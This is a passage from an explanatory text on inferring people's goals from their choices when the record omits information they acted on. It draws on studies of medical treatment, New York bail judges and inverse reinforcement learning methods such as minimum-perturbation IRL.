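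The estimated weight can even have the wrong sign. *Omitting continuous covariates in binary regression models* (Gasparin, Scarpa and Stanghellini, 2023) gives an approximate formula for the effect of leaving out a normally distributed hidden reason. Suppose the learner estimates a weight of +0.15 on a feature that has a correlation of 0.3 with a hidden reason whose weight is 1, with the feature and the hidden reason both measured in standard deviations. By the formula, the feature's true weight is about −0.13.

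More data won't correct any of this. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a learner whose features differ slightly from those behind the preferences it learns from. The statistical error shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but the error from the mismatch remains. A more flexible model won't help either. In the age example, the learner's model already reproduces the 42% and 18% perfectly. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the definition of omitted-variable bias to the nonlinear models used in machine learning, where the bias is still the difference between the answer without the hidden variables and the answer with them.

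Adding every recorded variable in the hope that some will stand in for the hidden reason can cause the opposite error, which Jung and colleagues call included-variable bias. American lenders once refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. An analyst who controlled for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, even though the lenders used neighbourhood to discriminate. In data on 2.2 million police stops in New York, Jung and colleagues found larger racial disparities in searches when they controlled only for the estimated risk that a person carried a weapon than when they controlled for everything in the data.

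### Weights that shrink towards zero

Ignoring a hidden reason that is unrelated to the recorded features does not bias their coefficients in linear regression, but it makes every weight too small in the noisy-choice rule.

For example, suppose the chart records an allergy that is equally common at every blood pressure and raises the log-odds of A by 1. Patients with the allergy get A 96% of the time if their blood pressure is low and 23% of the time if it isn't, compared with 90% and 10% for other patients. In the learner's data, which omit blood pressure, 41% of patients with the allergy get A, against 30% of the rest. That is a difference of 0.50 in log-odds, half the true weight, even though the allergy and blood pressure are independent.

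The weights shrink because of how the model sets its scale. The size of the economists' random shocks can't be inferred from choices alone, so the model fixes the variance of the difference between A's shock and B's at π²/3, or about 3.29. A hidden reason with standard deviation s (measured in log-odds) adds s² to the real variance. The model can't represent this extra noise directly, so it rescales everything, including the weights, until the variance is 3.29 again.

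This argument suggests that the learner should multiply the true weights by √(3.29 / (3.29 + s²)), or 1/√(1 + 0.30s²), to find what it will estimate. The sum of a normal variable and a logistic shock isn't quite logistic, however, and *Estimation of logistic regression parameters for complex survey data* (2023) uses a slightly stronger correction for normally distributed hidden terms, which comes to about

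1/√(1 + 0.35s²).

In *Logistic Regression*, Mood ran 1,000 simulations for each of three sizes of hidden reason, with the true weight on the recorded feature set to 1. The approximation comes close to the results but slightly understates the shrinkage.

| Standard deviation of the hidden reason, s | Weight by the approximation | Average weight in Mood's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
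| 1 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The formula can be less accurate when the hidden reason isn't normally distributed. In the example, blood pressure has a standard deviation of 1.9 in log-odds. With that value the formula gives 0.67 for the allergy, but the learner would actually find 0.50.

Linear regression avoids this problem because the outcome is measured in its own units. If the outcome were a drug dose in milligrams, a hidden reason would scatter the doses more widely around the fitted line. The regression would estimate that scatter separately, so the slope would not change.

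If the hidden reason is related to a recorded feature, both problems occur. Mood's formula gives the learned weight by adding the omitted-variable term to the true weight and then shrinking the total.

Shrinkage by itself leaves some conclusions intact. Mood points out that an unrelated hidden reason can't change the direction of an effect or the relative effects of different features in the same model. A driver's weights on scenery and travel time would shrink by the same factor, so the estimate of how many minutes the driver would give up for the view stays the same. But shrinkage can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose doctors at two hospitals have identical goals, but those at one hospital act on many more unrecorded signs. The learner will infer smaller weights for those doctors and may conclude that they care less about everything in the chart.

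### A new population

One reason to infer a reward function instead of tabulating behaviour is to predict what people will do when circumstances change. Suppose the same doctors move to a hospital where 75% of patients have low blood pressure. They will give A to 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10%, or 70%, of their patients. The learner still predicts 30%, because it uses a single gap of −0.85 for all patients.

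The doctors' goals are the same in both hospitals, but the patients differ, and the learner's estimate reflected both those goals and the first hospital's mix of patients. If the learner started again with data from the second hospital, it would estimate a gap of +0.85 and conclude that the doctors had reversed their preference. If it pooled equal numbers of patients from both, it would find A and B chosen equally often, infer a gap of zero, and describe the doctors as indifferent, even though their choices closely follow blood pressure in both hospitals.

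Recording age doesn't solve this, because the age weight is reliable only while the link between age and pressure holds. If a screening programme cut the share of old patients with low pressure from 40% to 10%, the doctors would give A to 18% of old patients, but the learner would still predict 42%.

Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) study unrecorded factors and changed populations together in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*. They warn against simply pooling data from different places, or taking the policy that worked best in one place and using it in another. A shift in hidden factors can also make expert demonstrations useless to a system that tries to imitate them, according to *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

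### When ignoring the reason does no harm

A learner can safely ignore the hidden reason if it only has to predict choices in the population it learned from. It will correctly predict that 30% of the next 1,000 patients at the first hospital will get A. If the record includes age, its predictions of 42% and 18% for the two age groups will also be right, even though its explanation for them is wrong. Those two predictions will stay right if the mix of old and young changes, as long as low pressure remains as common as before within each age group.

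Estimated effects on probability also stay accurate when the learner ignores a hidden reason that is unrelated to the recorded features. In *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, Cramer (2006) simulated choices that depended equally on a recorded feature, a hidden one and random noise. Leaving out the hidden feature cut the recorded feature's weight from 1.00 to 0.66, but its average effect on the probability of the choice was 0.129 with or without the hidden one. Omitting an unrelated variable also preserves the ranking that the remaining features give, so a marketing department that wants to know which customers are most likely to buy would lose little.

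A hidden reason is also harmless when it doesn't vary. In a ward where every patient has low pressure, the doctors give A 90% of the time, and the learner correctly estimates a gap of +2.2 for those patients. The intercept absorbs the hidden reason, so no recorded feature can pick up a false weight from it. But the estimate holds only for patients with low pressure, and the learner can't infer that limit from the record.

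Even at the first hospital, though, the learner would choose treatments less well than the doctors, who chose the better one for 90% of patients. If it acted on its inferred reward, it would give everyone B, which is the better treatment for 75% of patients, and every patient with low pressure would get the worse drug. If it instead copied the doctors' proportions and gave A to a random 30%, only 60% of patients would get the better treatment.

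*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example from driving. A driver responds when the car in front decelerates. The learner can't see this deceleration, which also affects the distance between the cars. Standard IRL then wrongly implies that any policy would match the driver's performance. In medicine, Liao and colleagues note that doctors withdraw treatment when a patient moves to comfort care, and that a system trained on records without that context may learn to withdraw treatment from other patients.

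## Telling a hidden reason from a mistake

Suppose a doctor gives Treatment B to a patient whose chart shows low blood pressure, when nearly every other doctor would give A. The doctor may have noticed something that the chart omits, may care unusually strongly about A's side effects, or may have made a mistake. The record is the same in all three cases, but the learner should draw a different conclusion about the doctor's goals in each. A learner that treats every odd choice as a mistake, or every one as having a good reason, will misinterpret some of them.

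### Why behaviour alone cannot separate them

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. The learner sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π. To make the task as easy as possible, the paper assumes the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

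Every reward function R is consistent with the observed policy π, because the learner can pair R with a planner that ignores it and always produces π. Doctors who always give treatment A when blood pressure is low and treatment B otherwise may want their patients to recover and choose well. But they would behave identically if they wanted to harm their patients and always chose the least effective way to do so, or if they had no goal and followed a fixed habit. Watching them in other hospitals would not help, because a doctor who tries to do harm and always fails would make the same choices as a good doctor there too.

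Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to find the correct one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The fixed habit with no goal adds almost nothing to that minimum, so it is among the simplest explanations. The harmful doctors who always fail are about as simple as the good doctors who succeed, because the learner only has to reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner minimise it.

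A realistic account of someone's goals is probably more complex than these, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of those people's goals would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim as a conjecture, and all their results on simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely. But the problem of the reversed sign remains even if the conjecture is false.

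They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" that observation can't supply, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about when somebody else has made a mistake, so they must share some of these assumptions. The noisy-choice rule is also a strong normative assumption, since it treats all errors as random.

Hidden reasons make this harder because the learner also has to infer what information people were acting on. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner is given the situation the person is responding to, but a learner without the blood pressure readings has to work out what the doctors knew as well as their goals and competence.

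### Goals as thresholds

One approach is to assume that the demonstrator is competent and see what can be inferred from their choices. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, do this for yes-or-no decisions that have a right answer the chooser doesn't know for certain. They call the problem inverse decision theory, a name they take from earlier work on doctors' treatment decisions.

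In their main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q(x) be the probability that a patient with chart x is having one. Treating a patient who isn't costs c, and failing to treat a patient who is costs 1 − c. (A single number is enough because only the relative size of the two costs affects the decision.) The expected cost of treating is c(1 − q(x)) and the expected cost of not treating is (1 − c)q(x). The doctor should therefore treat when

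c(1 − q(x)) ≤ (1 − c)q(x), which simplifies to q(x) ≥ c.

The threshold c expresses the doctor's goal. A doctor with a threshold of 0.1 considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

A learner who knows q(x) for each patient can rank the patients by risk and find the point where the doctor starts treating. To locate c to within a distance e, the learner needs at least one patient whose risk is just above c and one whose risk is just below it, both within e. Let p_c be the density of patients near the threshold. The chance that a given patient falls in the interval just above c is then about p_c e, and the chance that m patients all miss it is at most exp(−p_c e m). The same goes for the interval below. For the learner to succeed with probability 1 − δ, it is enough that

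m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c e).

If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 369 decisions are enough to locate c to within 0.01 with 95% probability. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, the learner needs 3,689. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

If every case is clear, the learner can't find c. A doctor who knows for certain which patients are having heart attacks will treat those patients and nobody else, whether c is 0.1 or 0.9. Laidlaw and Russell make the same point about quarantine. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so we can't learn from that decision how people weigh liberty against public health. We would learn much more from their decisions about a traveller with symptoms and no test.

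The method also tolerates some kinds of mistake. Suppose the doctor has time to check only blood pressure and heart rate, but uses those two well. A learner that knows this can calculate the risk from those two measurements and find c as before. If the learner doesn't know which measurements the doctor used, it can still find c under an extra technical condition, but the number of decisions it needs grows with 1/e² instead of 1/e.

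These doctors use less information than the record contains, whereas a doctor with a hidden reason uses more. A hidden reason is a much worse problem for the learner, because the doctor applies the threshold to the risk as they see it. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the learner knows how charts relate to heart attacks, and they acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice. More data can improve the learner's estimate of the risk given the chart, but the learner still can't estimate the risk given both the chart and the patient's grey face, because the record doesn't include the face.

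A doctor who could tell with certainty from a patient's face whether they were having a heart attack would treat only the patients who were. That would be 20% of those whose charts imply a 20% risk, and 70% of those whose charts imply a 70% risk. Because every case is clear to the doctor, these choices contain no information about c. But the learner would see a treatment rate that rises steadily with charted risk and passes one half at a risk of 0.5. Whatever the doctor's real threshold was, the learner would naturally conclude that it was 0.5 and that the doctor was a little erratic.

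This also affects a test for discrimination that Laidlaw and Russell propose, in which the learner estimates a separate threshold for each group of patients, such as insured and uninsured patients. Suppose the doctor has a threshold of 0.1 for everybody but can read the faces of insured patients only, perhaps because they get longer appointments. The learner would estimate thresholds of about 0.5 for insured patients and 0.1 for uninsured patients, and might infer that the doctor cares less about missed heart attacks among the insured.

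When private information is imperfect, as it usually is, the data may still confine c to a range. A learner can also ask the more modest question of whether any combination of threshold and private information could make the choices sensible.

### A test that allows for any private information

Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows how to tell a hidden reason from a mistake when the record includes some outcomes as well as choices. In the main example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and a released defendant may fail to appear in court. The result depends on four premises.

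The judge wants to avoid both releasing someone who then fails to appear and jailing someone who would have appeared. If the weights on these two errors add up to 1, and c is the weight on jailing someone needlessly, the judge should jail defendants whose risk of failing to appear is above c and release those below it. At exactly c, the judge may do either. This is the same threshold rule as the doctor's, with jail in place of treatment.

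Rambachan places no limit on the judge's private information. The judge sees the recorded characteristics and anything else that comes up in the courtroom, however revealing, and different judges may notice different things. Judges only have to assess risk accurately given what they know, so that if a judge assigns a group of defendants a 30% risk of failing to appear, 30% of them would fail to appear.

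The third premise deals with what the researchers call the selective labels problem, which is that the outcomes of defendants whom the judge jailed are missing. Because of this, the learner needs an upper limit on the share of jailed defendants who would have failed to appear. Hospitals and employers have the same problem, since a doctor may never find out whether an untested patient had a heart attack, and a manager never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed.

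Finally, Rambachan imposes an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some variables affect one part of a model but do not directly affect another. The restriction divides the recorded characteristics into two sets. Those in x₀ may change how the judge weighs the two errors, while those in x₁ may affect only the judge's estimate of the risk. For example, age would belong in x₀ if a judge were more lenient towards young defendants as a matter of principle. The number of court dates a defendant has missed would belong in x₁ if it mattered only as evidence of risk. Like the characteristics in x₁, the judge's private information may affect only the estimate of risk.

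Let μ₁(x₀, x₁) be the share of released defendants with given characteristics who fail to appear, and let μ̄₀(x₀, x₁) be the upper limit on the share of jailed defendants with those characteristics who would have failed. Rambachan proves that the judge's choices are consistent with the four premises if and only if, for every x₀,

max μ₁(x₀, x₁) ≤ min μ̄₀(x₀, x₁).

The maximum is over all values of x₁ at which the judge released anybody, and the minimum is over all values at which the judge jailed anybody. The condition requires that, among defendants with the same x₀, no group of released defendants missed court more often than any group of jailed defendants could have.

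The inequality must hold because the judge released only defendants whose risk they estimated at c or less. Since these estimates are accurate, the failure rate in any released group is an average of numbers no greater than c, so it can't exceed c. By the same reasoning, the failure rate in any jailed group must be at least c. The threshold therefore lies between the two sides of the inequality.

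The converse also holds, because whenever the inequality is satisfied, the learner can invent private information that would justify the choices. Suppose the judge receives only a reliable tip to release or jail each defendant. If the defendants with a tip to release have risk below c and those with a tip to jail have risk above c, a sensible judge will follow every tip.

### A ranking that no information excuses

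A judge might deal with two groups of defendants of the same age, one that has missed several court dates and one that has missed none.

| Past missed court dates | Released defendants who failed to appear | Jailed defendants who would have failed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Several | 40% | 70% |
| None | 10% | 25% |

A judge who releases a group of defendants that fails to appear 40% of the time must have a risk threshold for jailing of at least 40%. If the same judge jails a group in which at most 25% would have failed to appear, the threshold must also be at most 25%. No threshold satisfies both conditions, so the judge has systematically misjudged risk.

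The judge's private information can't justify this ranking, because the 40% failure rate is for defendants released after the judge had used that information. The judge may have questioned everyone in the first group closely and released only the most trustworthy, but 40% of those released still failed to appear. Jailing 100 randomly chosen defendants from those released, and releasing 100 of the jailed defendants with no missed dates, would have prevented at least 15 failures to appear on average, with the same number of people in jail.

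Some decisions that look equally odd would pass the test. If only 20% of the released defendants with several missed dates had failed to appear, any threshold between 0.20 and 0.25 would explain the judge's choices. The judge would still release some people with bad records and jail others with clean ones, but might have had good reasons in each case.

The 25% limit can be calculated from other judges' cases if chance decides which judge hears each case. This judge's own cases aren't enough, since nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. Suppose this judge sees 100 defendants with no missed dates and releases 60 of them, of whom 6 fail to appear. More lenient judges release 94 of every 100 such defendants, and 10 of those fail. Even if all 6 of the people they jailed would have failed too, the total is at most 16 in every 100. The stricter judge sees the same mix of defendants,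 so at most 16 of those 100 would fail if all were released. Six of the 16 are among the people the stricter judge released, which leaves at most 10 of the 40 in jail, or 25%. The calculation works even if the judges have different goals or noticed different things.

### When any behaviour can be excused

Without the exclusion restriction, the judge in the table would pass. If missed court dates may affect the judge's goals directly, each group can have its own threshold, anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70 for defendants with several missed dates and from 0.10 to 0.25 for those with none. The judge would then be more forgiving towards people who had missed court before, which would be a strange goal, but the data don't rule it out. Rambachan shows that when every recorded characteristic may affect the judge's goals, any behaviour can be rationalised as long as the jailed defendants in each group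 could have been at least as risky as the released ones.

The judge would also pass if the unseen outcomes could take any value. The 25% limit would become 100%, and the judge might have foreseen who would fail to appear and jailed exactly those people.

This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, applied to a judge's decisions. Rambachan largely fixes the planner by assuming that the judge estimates risks accurately and acts on them, but places almost no restrictions on the judge's information. Another assumption is then needed to limit the judge's possible goals, and Rambachan uses the exclusion restriction. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because no record of the judge's choices could establish it.

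Rambachan's test resolves every uncertainty in the judge's favour, so passing it is only weak evidence of good judgement. If a judge decides by flipping a coin, then among defendants with identical records, those released will be as risky on average as those jailed. The same pattern might come from a judge who was exactly indifferent between the two options. The coin-flipper will fail the test only if some groups are much riskier than others and the limits on unseen outcomes are tight enough to reveal this.

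### Bail judges in New York

Rambachan applied the test to bail decisions in New York City, using records of all arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. After exclusions, 569,256 cases and 265 judges remained, and Rambachan tested the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. New York's bail judges work shifts on a rotating calendar, so the judge a defendant gets depends largely on timing. Among cases from the same courtroom and period, lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants, although a formal check showed some imbalance for young Black defendants.

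The recorded characteristics divided the defendants into 134,062 groups with about four cases each, far too few to estimate failure rates. Rambachan therefore trained a model to predict failure to appear, using defendants other judges had released, and sorted everyone into ten bands of predicted risk. Merging groups this way can hide a bad ranking but can't create one.

The table gives the share of the 25 judges who failed the test under different exclusion restrictions. The last column corrects for testing many judges, some of whom may fail by chance.

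| Characteristics that may affect the judge's goals | Failed, uncorrected | Failed, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The main result, that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes, therefore means at least five of the city's 25 busiest bail judges. The published version, Rambachan (2024), gives the same minimum, though its summary refers to mistakes about "misconduct risk" instead of failure to appear. Giving judges more freedom in their goals should make the test easier to pass, but the highest figure comes from allowing for both race and felony charges, probably because Rambachan re-estimated the risk bands for each version.

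Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, found that at least 64% of the judges failed when a new arrest was counted as well as a failure to appear. When they let judges weigh failure to appear, non-violent crime and violent crime separately, the minimum was again 20%. They also estimated how widespread the mistakes were among judges who failed the uncorrected test. Allowing for race and age, they had to set aside groups of defendants that made up about 31% of the median judge's cases before that judge's decisions fitted the premises.

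Each judge's worst misranking involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest bands of predicted risk. Where the estimates were precise enough to tell, judges underreacted to risk, treating the safest and the most dangerous defendants as more alike than they were.

Finding this pattern does not fully reveal a judge's goals. Suppose the true risks in two groups are 80% and 20%, so that the odds of failing to appear are 16 times higher in the first group. A judge who believes the risks are 67% and 33% acts as though the odds were only 4 times higher, and so does one who believes they are 75% and 43%. Rambachan can estimate how much a judge underestimates the difference between groups, but not whether the judge's beliefs are too high or too low overall. A judge who overestimates everyone's risk and tolerates more of it will release the same people as one who does neither.

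### Replacing the judges

Rambachan also simulated what would happen if an algorithm took over some of these decisions. The results depend on how a policymaker weighs needless detention against failure to appear. Because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, the comparisons use the worst outcome compatible with the data.

For most weightings, letting the algorithm make every decision improved on the judges who had failed the test. But when needless detention was weighted 0.3 to 0.8 times as heavily as a failure to appear, the algorithm did no better than these judges. Full automation reduced worst-case welfare by up to 25% for some weightings. Using the algorithm only for defendants in the two lowest and two highest risk bands never did worse than leaving these judges in charge, and it raised worst-case welfare by up to 20%.

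Rambachan's explanation is that these judges have useful private information about the defendants in the middle, which outweighs any difference between their goals and the policymaker's. Automating the decisions of the judges who had passed the test also reduced welfare for a range of weightings. So a judge can misread the extreme cases and still know something valuable about the ordinary ones, and a learner who dismissed such a judge as irrational would lose that knowledge. The simulations assume that the algorithm's decisions are final, whereas in practice judges could overrule them. The data also predate a 2019 reform that changed when New York judges can set bail.

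### Stronger conclusions from stronger assumptions

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) reached a more sweeping conclusion in an earlier study of the same city, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained an algorithm to predict failure to appear and found that judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants it ranked riskiest. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear.

The judges might have known the risks and been willing to accept them. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with stricter ones who saw similar defendants. If all judges ranked defendants correctly by risk, the stricter ones would jail everyone the lenient ones jailed, plus the riskiest of those the lenient ones released. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all their additional detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

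They then simulated releasing defendants strictly in order of predicted risk. This could cut failures to appear by about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by about 42% without more failures to appear. They assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, which rules out the judges having private information about risk. They report qualitatively similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges could see.

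According to Rambachan, this approach needs three assumptions to show that judges make mistakes: their goals don't depend on the defendant's characteristics, they all share the same goals, and they all have the same private information. Rambachan drops all three by testing each judge separately, but reaches a narrower conclusion, about some of the 25 busiest judges instead of judges as a whole.

Kleinberg and colleagues also tested directly whether the judges' hidden reasons were good ones. They trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the record, then released defendants in order of their predicted chance of release. The model used only the record, so a judge with useful private information should have done better. Instead, the model did much better than the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever makes judges depart from their usual pattern, such as their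 mood or a defendant's appearance, is noise.

This is good evidence that the hidden reasons did not help judges predict who would fail to appear or commit a crime, but weaker evidence that the judges' departures from the usual pattern were mistakes. A judge who departed from it to keep a parent at home with their children would also do worse than the model at preventing failures to appear, but would have a reason for doing so.

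### Mistakes and the exclusion restriction

Rambachan's test is open to the same objection. Under the test, a judge makes a mistake if no goal that respects the exclusion restriction could explain the choices, but the restriction may be wrong. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which judges may learn about in court but which the New York data omit. If most of the released defendants in the earlier table who had missed several court dates were single parents, and the judge was willing to accept a 40% risk to avoid separating them from their children, the judge would fail the test without having misjudged anyone's risk.

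Rambachan and Ludwig point out that a hidden motive would cause a false alarm only if the unrecorded circumstance made defendants more likely to miss court and also made the judge more reluctant to jail them, or did the reverse on both counts. If single parents were less likely to miss court, a judge's sympathy for them would not produce a ranking that fails the test.

Rambachan suggests that researchers can choose the restriction by following earlier studies, by consulting the law or ethical norms on what should influence the decision, or by trying several restrictions and reporting how the results change. The law is a good guide for auditing the courts. New York law at the time required bail judges to consider only the risk of failing to appear, so a judge who jailed people for other reasons was departing from the law, whether or not those reasons were mistaken. But the law is a poor guide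 for inferring a judge's goals, because the judge may have motives that the law forbids acting on.

Trying several restrictions is more useful for this purpose. The New York results show that at least five of the judges made choices that no special treatment based on race and age, however extreme, could explain. But researchers can only try restrictions based on recorded characteristics, so they can't test for sympathy toward single parents this way. A learner who trusts the judges more than the restriction could instead assume that the judges were right and measure how much information would have to be missing from the record for them to be right.

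## How much would have to be hidden for the demonstrator to be right

Benac and colleagues propose a method, minimum-perturbation IRL, to measure how much a medical record omits. They assume that the doctors chose almost optimally, and look for the least missing information that would make the recorded choices fit that assumption. The resulting number helps an analyst decide how far to trust a dataset, though the method doesn't try to recover the missing information itself. A large number is a reason to collect better data or treat later analyses with caution, while a small one supports using the records to evaluate new treatment policies.

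### The smallest hidden factor

The data consist of episodes, such as one patient's stay in intensive care, and each episode is a series of recorded situations x and actions a. The method gives each episode n a hidden factor z_n, a list of numbers that stands for everything relevant the record omits. The learner then solves a constrained problem:

minimise Σ ‖z_n‖ over the hidden factors and the reward function,

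subject to Σ mismatch(a, π(z_n, x)) ≤ ζ.

Here ‖z_n‖ is the size of the hidden factor, and π is the best policy for the reward function, which may now depend on z_n. The mismatch is large when π gives the recorded action a low probability, and ζ is the maximum total mismatch allowed. z_n stays fixed throughout an episode, but it can contain many numbers, so it can represent a blood pressure that changes every hour.

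If ζ is large enough, ordinary IRL satisfies the constraint and every z_n can be zero. As ζ shrinks, the learner has to account for pairs of patients with identical records and different treatments. No single policy can match both, so at least one patient in each pair needs a hidden factor. The learner could reduce the mismatch to zero by storing each episode's entire list of actions in z_n. That would make any behaviour look optimal, so the learner has to look for the smallest factor that works.

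The "smallest" hidden factor is not well defined until the learner fixes how z_n enters the reward. Suppose low blood pressure raises the reward of Treatment A by φz_n, where z_n is the hidden factor and φ is a weight the learner can choose. A factor of 4.4 with a weight of 1 has the same effect as a factor of 0.0044 with a weight of 1,000, so the learner could make the hidden factor arbitrarily small without changing any predicted choice.

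Benac and colleagues prevent this by removing the adjustable weight. Their reward function is

r(z_n, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ κ(x, μ_k) z_n,k,a,

where r̄ is a base reward shared by all episodes and the sum runs over K points μ_k in the space of recorded situations. The kernel κ(x, μ_k) equals exp(−‖x − μ_k‖² / 2σ²), so it is 1 when the situation is exactly at the point μ_k and falls towards zero further away. The coefficient z_n,k,a is therefore a bonus or penalty for action a, in episode n, in situations close to point k. Doubling the coefficient doubles the change in reward. The size of z_n is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, and each coefficient counts once per episode however many decisions it affects.

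### Fitting it in two phases

In phase one, the learner sets every z_n to zero and runs ordinary IRL on the record. It fits the base reward and the long-run values Q together, penalizing values that don't follow from the rewards. The values need to follow only approximately, because the learner has no model of how patients respond to treatment and must rely on the changes recorded in the data.

In phase two, the learner freezes the base reward and fits the coefficients for each episode. It can also move the kernels and adjust the long-run values. It still tries to make the recorded actions probable, but now under three penalties:

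- The first again requires the values to follow from the rewards. Without it, the learner could adjust the values to copy the doctors' actions without finding any reward that explains them.
- The second charges for the size of the coefficients, with an extra term that encourages the learner to switch off whole kernels it doesn't need.
- The third keeps the values for an episode with no hidden factor close to those from phase one, so that any improvement has to come from the hidden factors.

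In the earlier example with two treatments, the record contains only the totals, 300 patients on A and 700 on B, so one kernel with a value of 1 is enough. Phase one gives every patient a reward gap of −0.85. For simplicity, suppose that phase two must give every recorded choice a probability of at least 0.9, which requires a gap of +2.2 for patients on A and −2.2 for patients on B. Each patient on A then needs a push of 3.04 towards A, and each patient on B a push of 1.35 towards B. The average size of the push across all patients is 1.86.

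### Navigation, cancer and intensive care

Benac and colleagues first tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks, with 500 trajectories each. In the first, an agent starts at the bottom of a square and moves up to the centre, where it must turn left or right. The agent observes which side is rewarded, but the learner observes only the agent's position. In the other two tasks, the agent jumps to the top of the square after reaching the side and must choose again. One hidden bit (a yes-or-no fact) determines both turns in the dependent version, while each turn has its own hidden bit in the independent version.

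Benac and colleagues then used a simulator of brain tumour treatment, in which an expert decides each month for up to 30 months whether to give chemotherapy. The expert sees the drug concentration, the month and three measurements of the tumour. They hid different parts of this information from the learner, again using 500 trajectories.

The real data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital, and covered 1,684 intensive care admissions with dangerously low blood pressure. At each step the clinicians gave fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither.

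The table gives the share of actions that each method matched. For navigation, it includes only the regions where the agent had to turn, since ordinary IRL matched almost all actions elsewhere.

| Task | What the learner sees | Ordinary IRL | With hidden factors | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two dependent turns | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
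| Navigation, two independent turns | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but one tumour measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Month and two tumour measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Month only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All 14 clinical variables and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
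| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

Within each set of tasks, the size rises as the learner loses useful information. The intensive care results also suggest that the size doesn't depend only on how many columns are missing. Adding variables that predict treatment poorly reduced it only from 13.66 to 13.56, while adding the useful ones brought it down to 5.63.

The method also located where information was missing. In the navigation tasks, the learned bonuses and penalties clustered around the turns, and the hidden factors separated into two groups when there was one hidden bit and four when there were two. In the cancer task with only the month recorded, ordinary IRL did badly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the method placed large coefficients near those months. These locations may be more useful to a hospital than the overall size, because they indicate which decisions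 need better notes.

### What the size measures

The sizes 1.2, 1.1 and 2.7 are in the right order for one, one and two hidden bits, but the method adds up changes in reward rather than counting bits. An agent that turns left twice needs a push to the left in two places, whether or not other agents mix left and right turns. One kernel broad enough to cover both places could supply both pushes, which may be why the dependent task needed no larger a change in reward than the single-turn task.

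The scale is also partly a matter of convention. Benac and colleagues divide the values by a "temperature" of 0.3 before applying the noisy-choice rule, and they keep it fixed because changing it would change the sizes. In the example of the two treatments, a temperature of 0.3 would reduce the average size from 1.86 to 0.56 even though the choices are the same. The sizes also depend on the number and width of the kernels and the strength of the penalties. So 5.63 in intensive care and 2.7 in navigation aren't comparable, and neither is large or small in itself.

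In the constrained problem, the size is a lower bound on what is missing, given these conventions and assuming the doctors chose well. The two-phase algorithm can overshoot that bound because it freezes the base reward. If the learner in the example could also choose the shared gap, it would choose −2.2. The patients on B would then need no push, the 300 on A would need 4.4 each, and the average would be 1.32 instead of 1.86. Benac and colleagues freeze the reward so that the hidden factors explain only what the record can't.

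The assumption that the doctors chose well matters more, because the method counts every mistake as missing information. The learner gives the 75 patients who wrongly got A the same push as the 225 who needed it. In a hospital where doctors chose between A and B by flipping a coin, the shared gap would be zero and every patient would need a push of 2.2. The method would report more missing information in that hospital than in the one with the unrecorded blood pressure, even though the doctors flipping coins had no hidden reasons. Rambachan's test can detect some mistakes whatever the chooser privately knew, but it needs data on outcomes.

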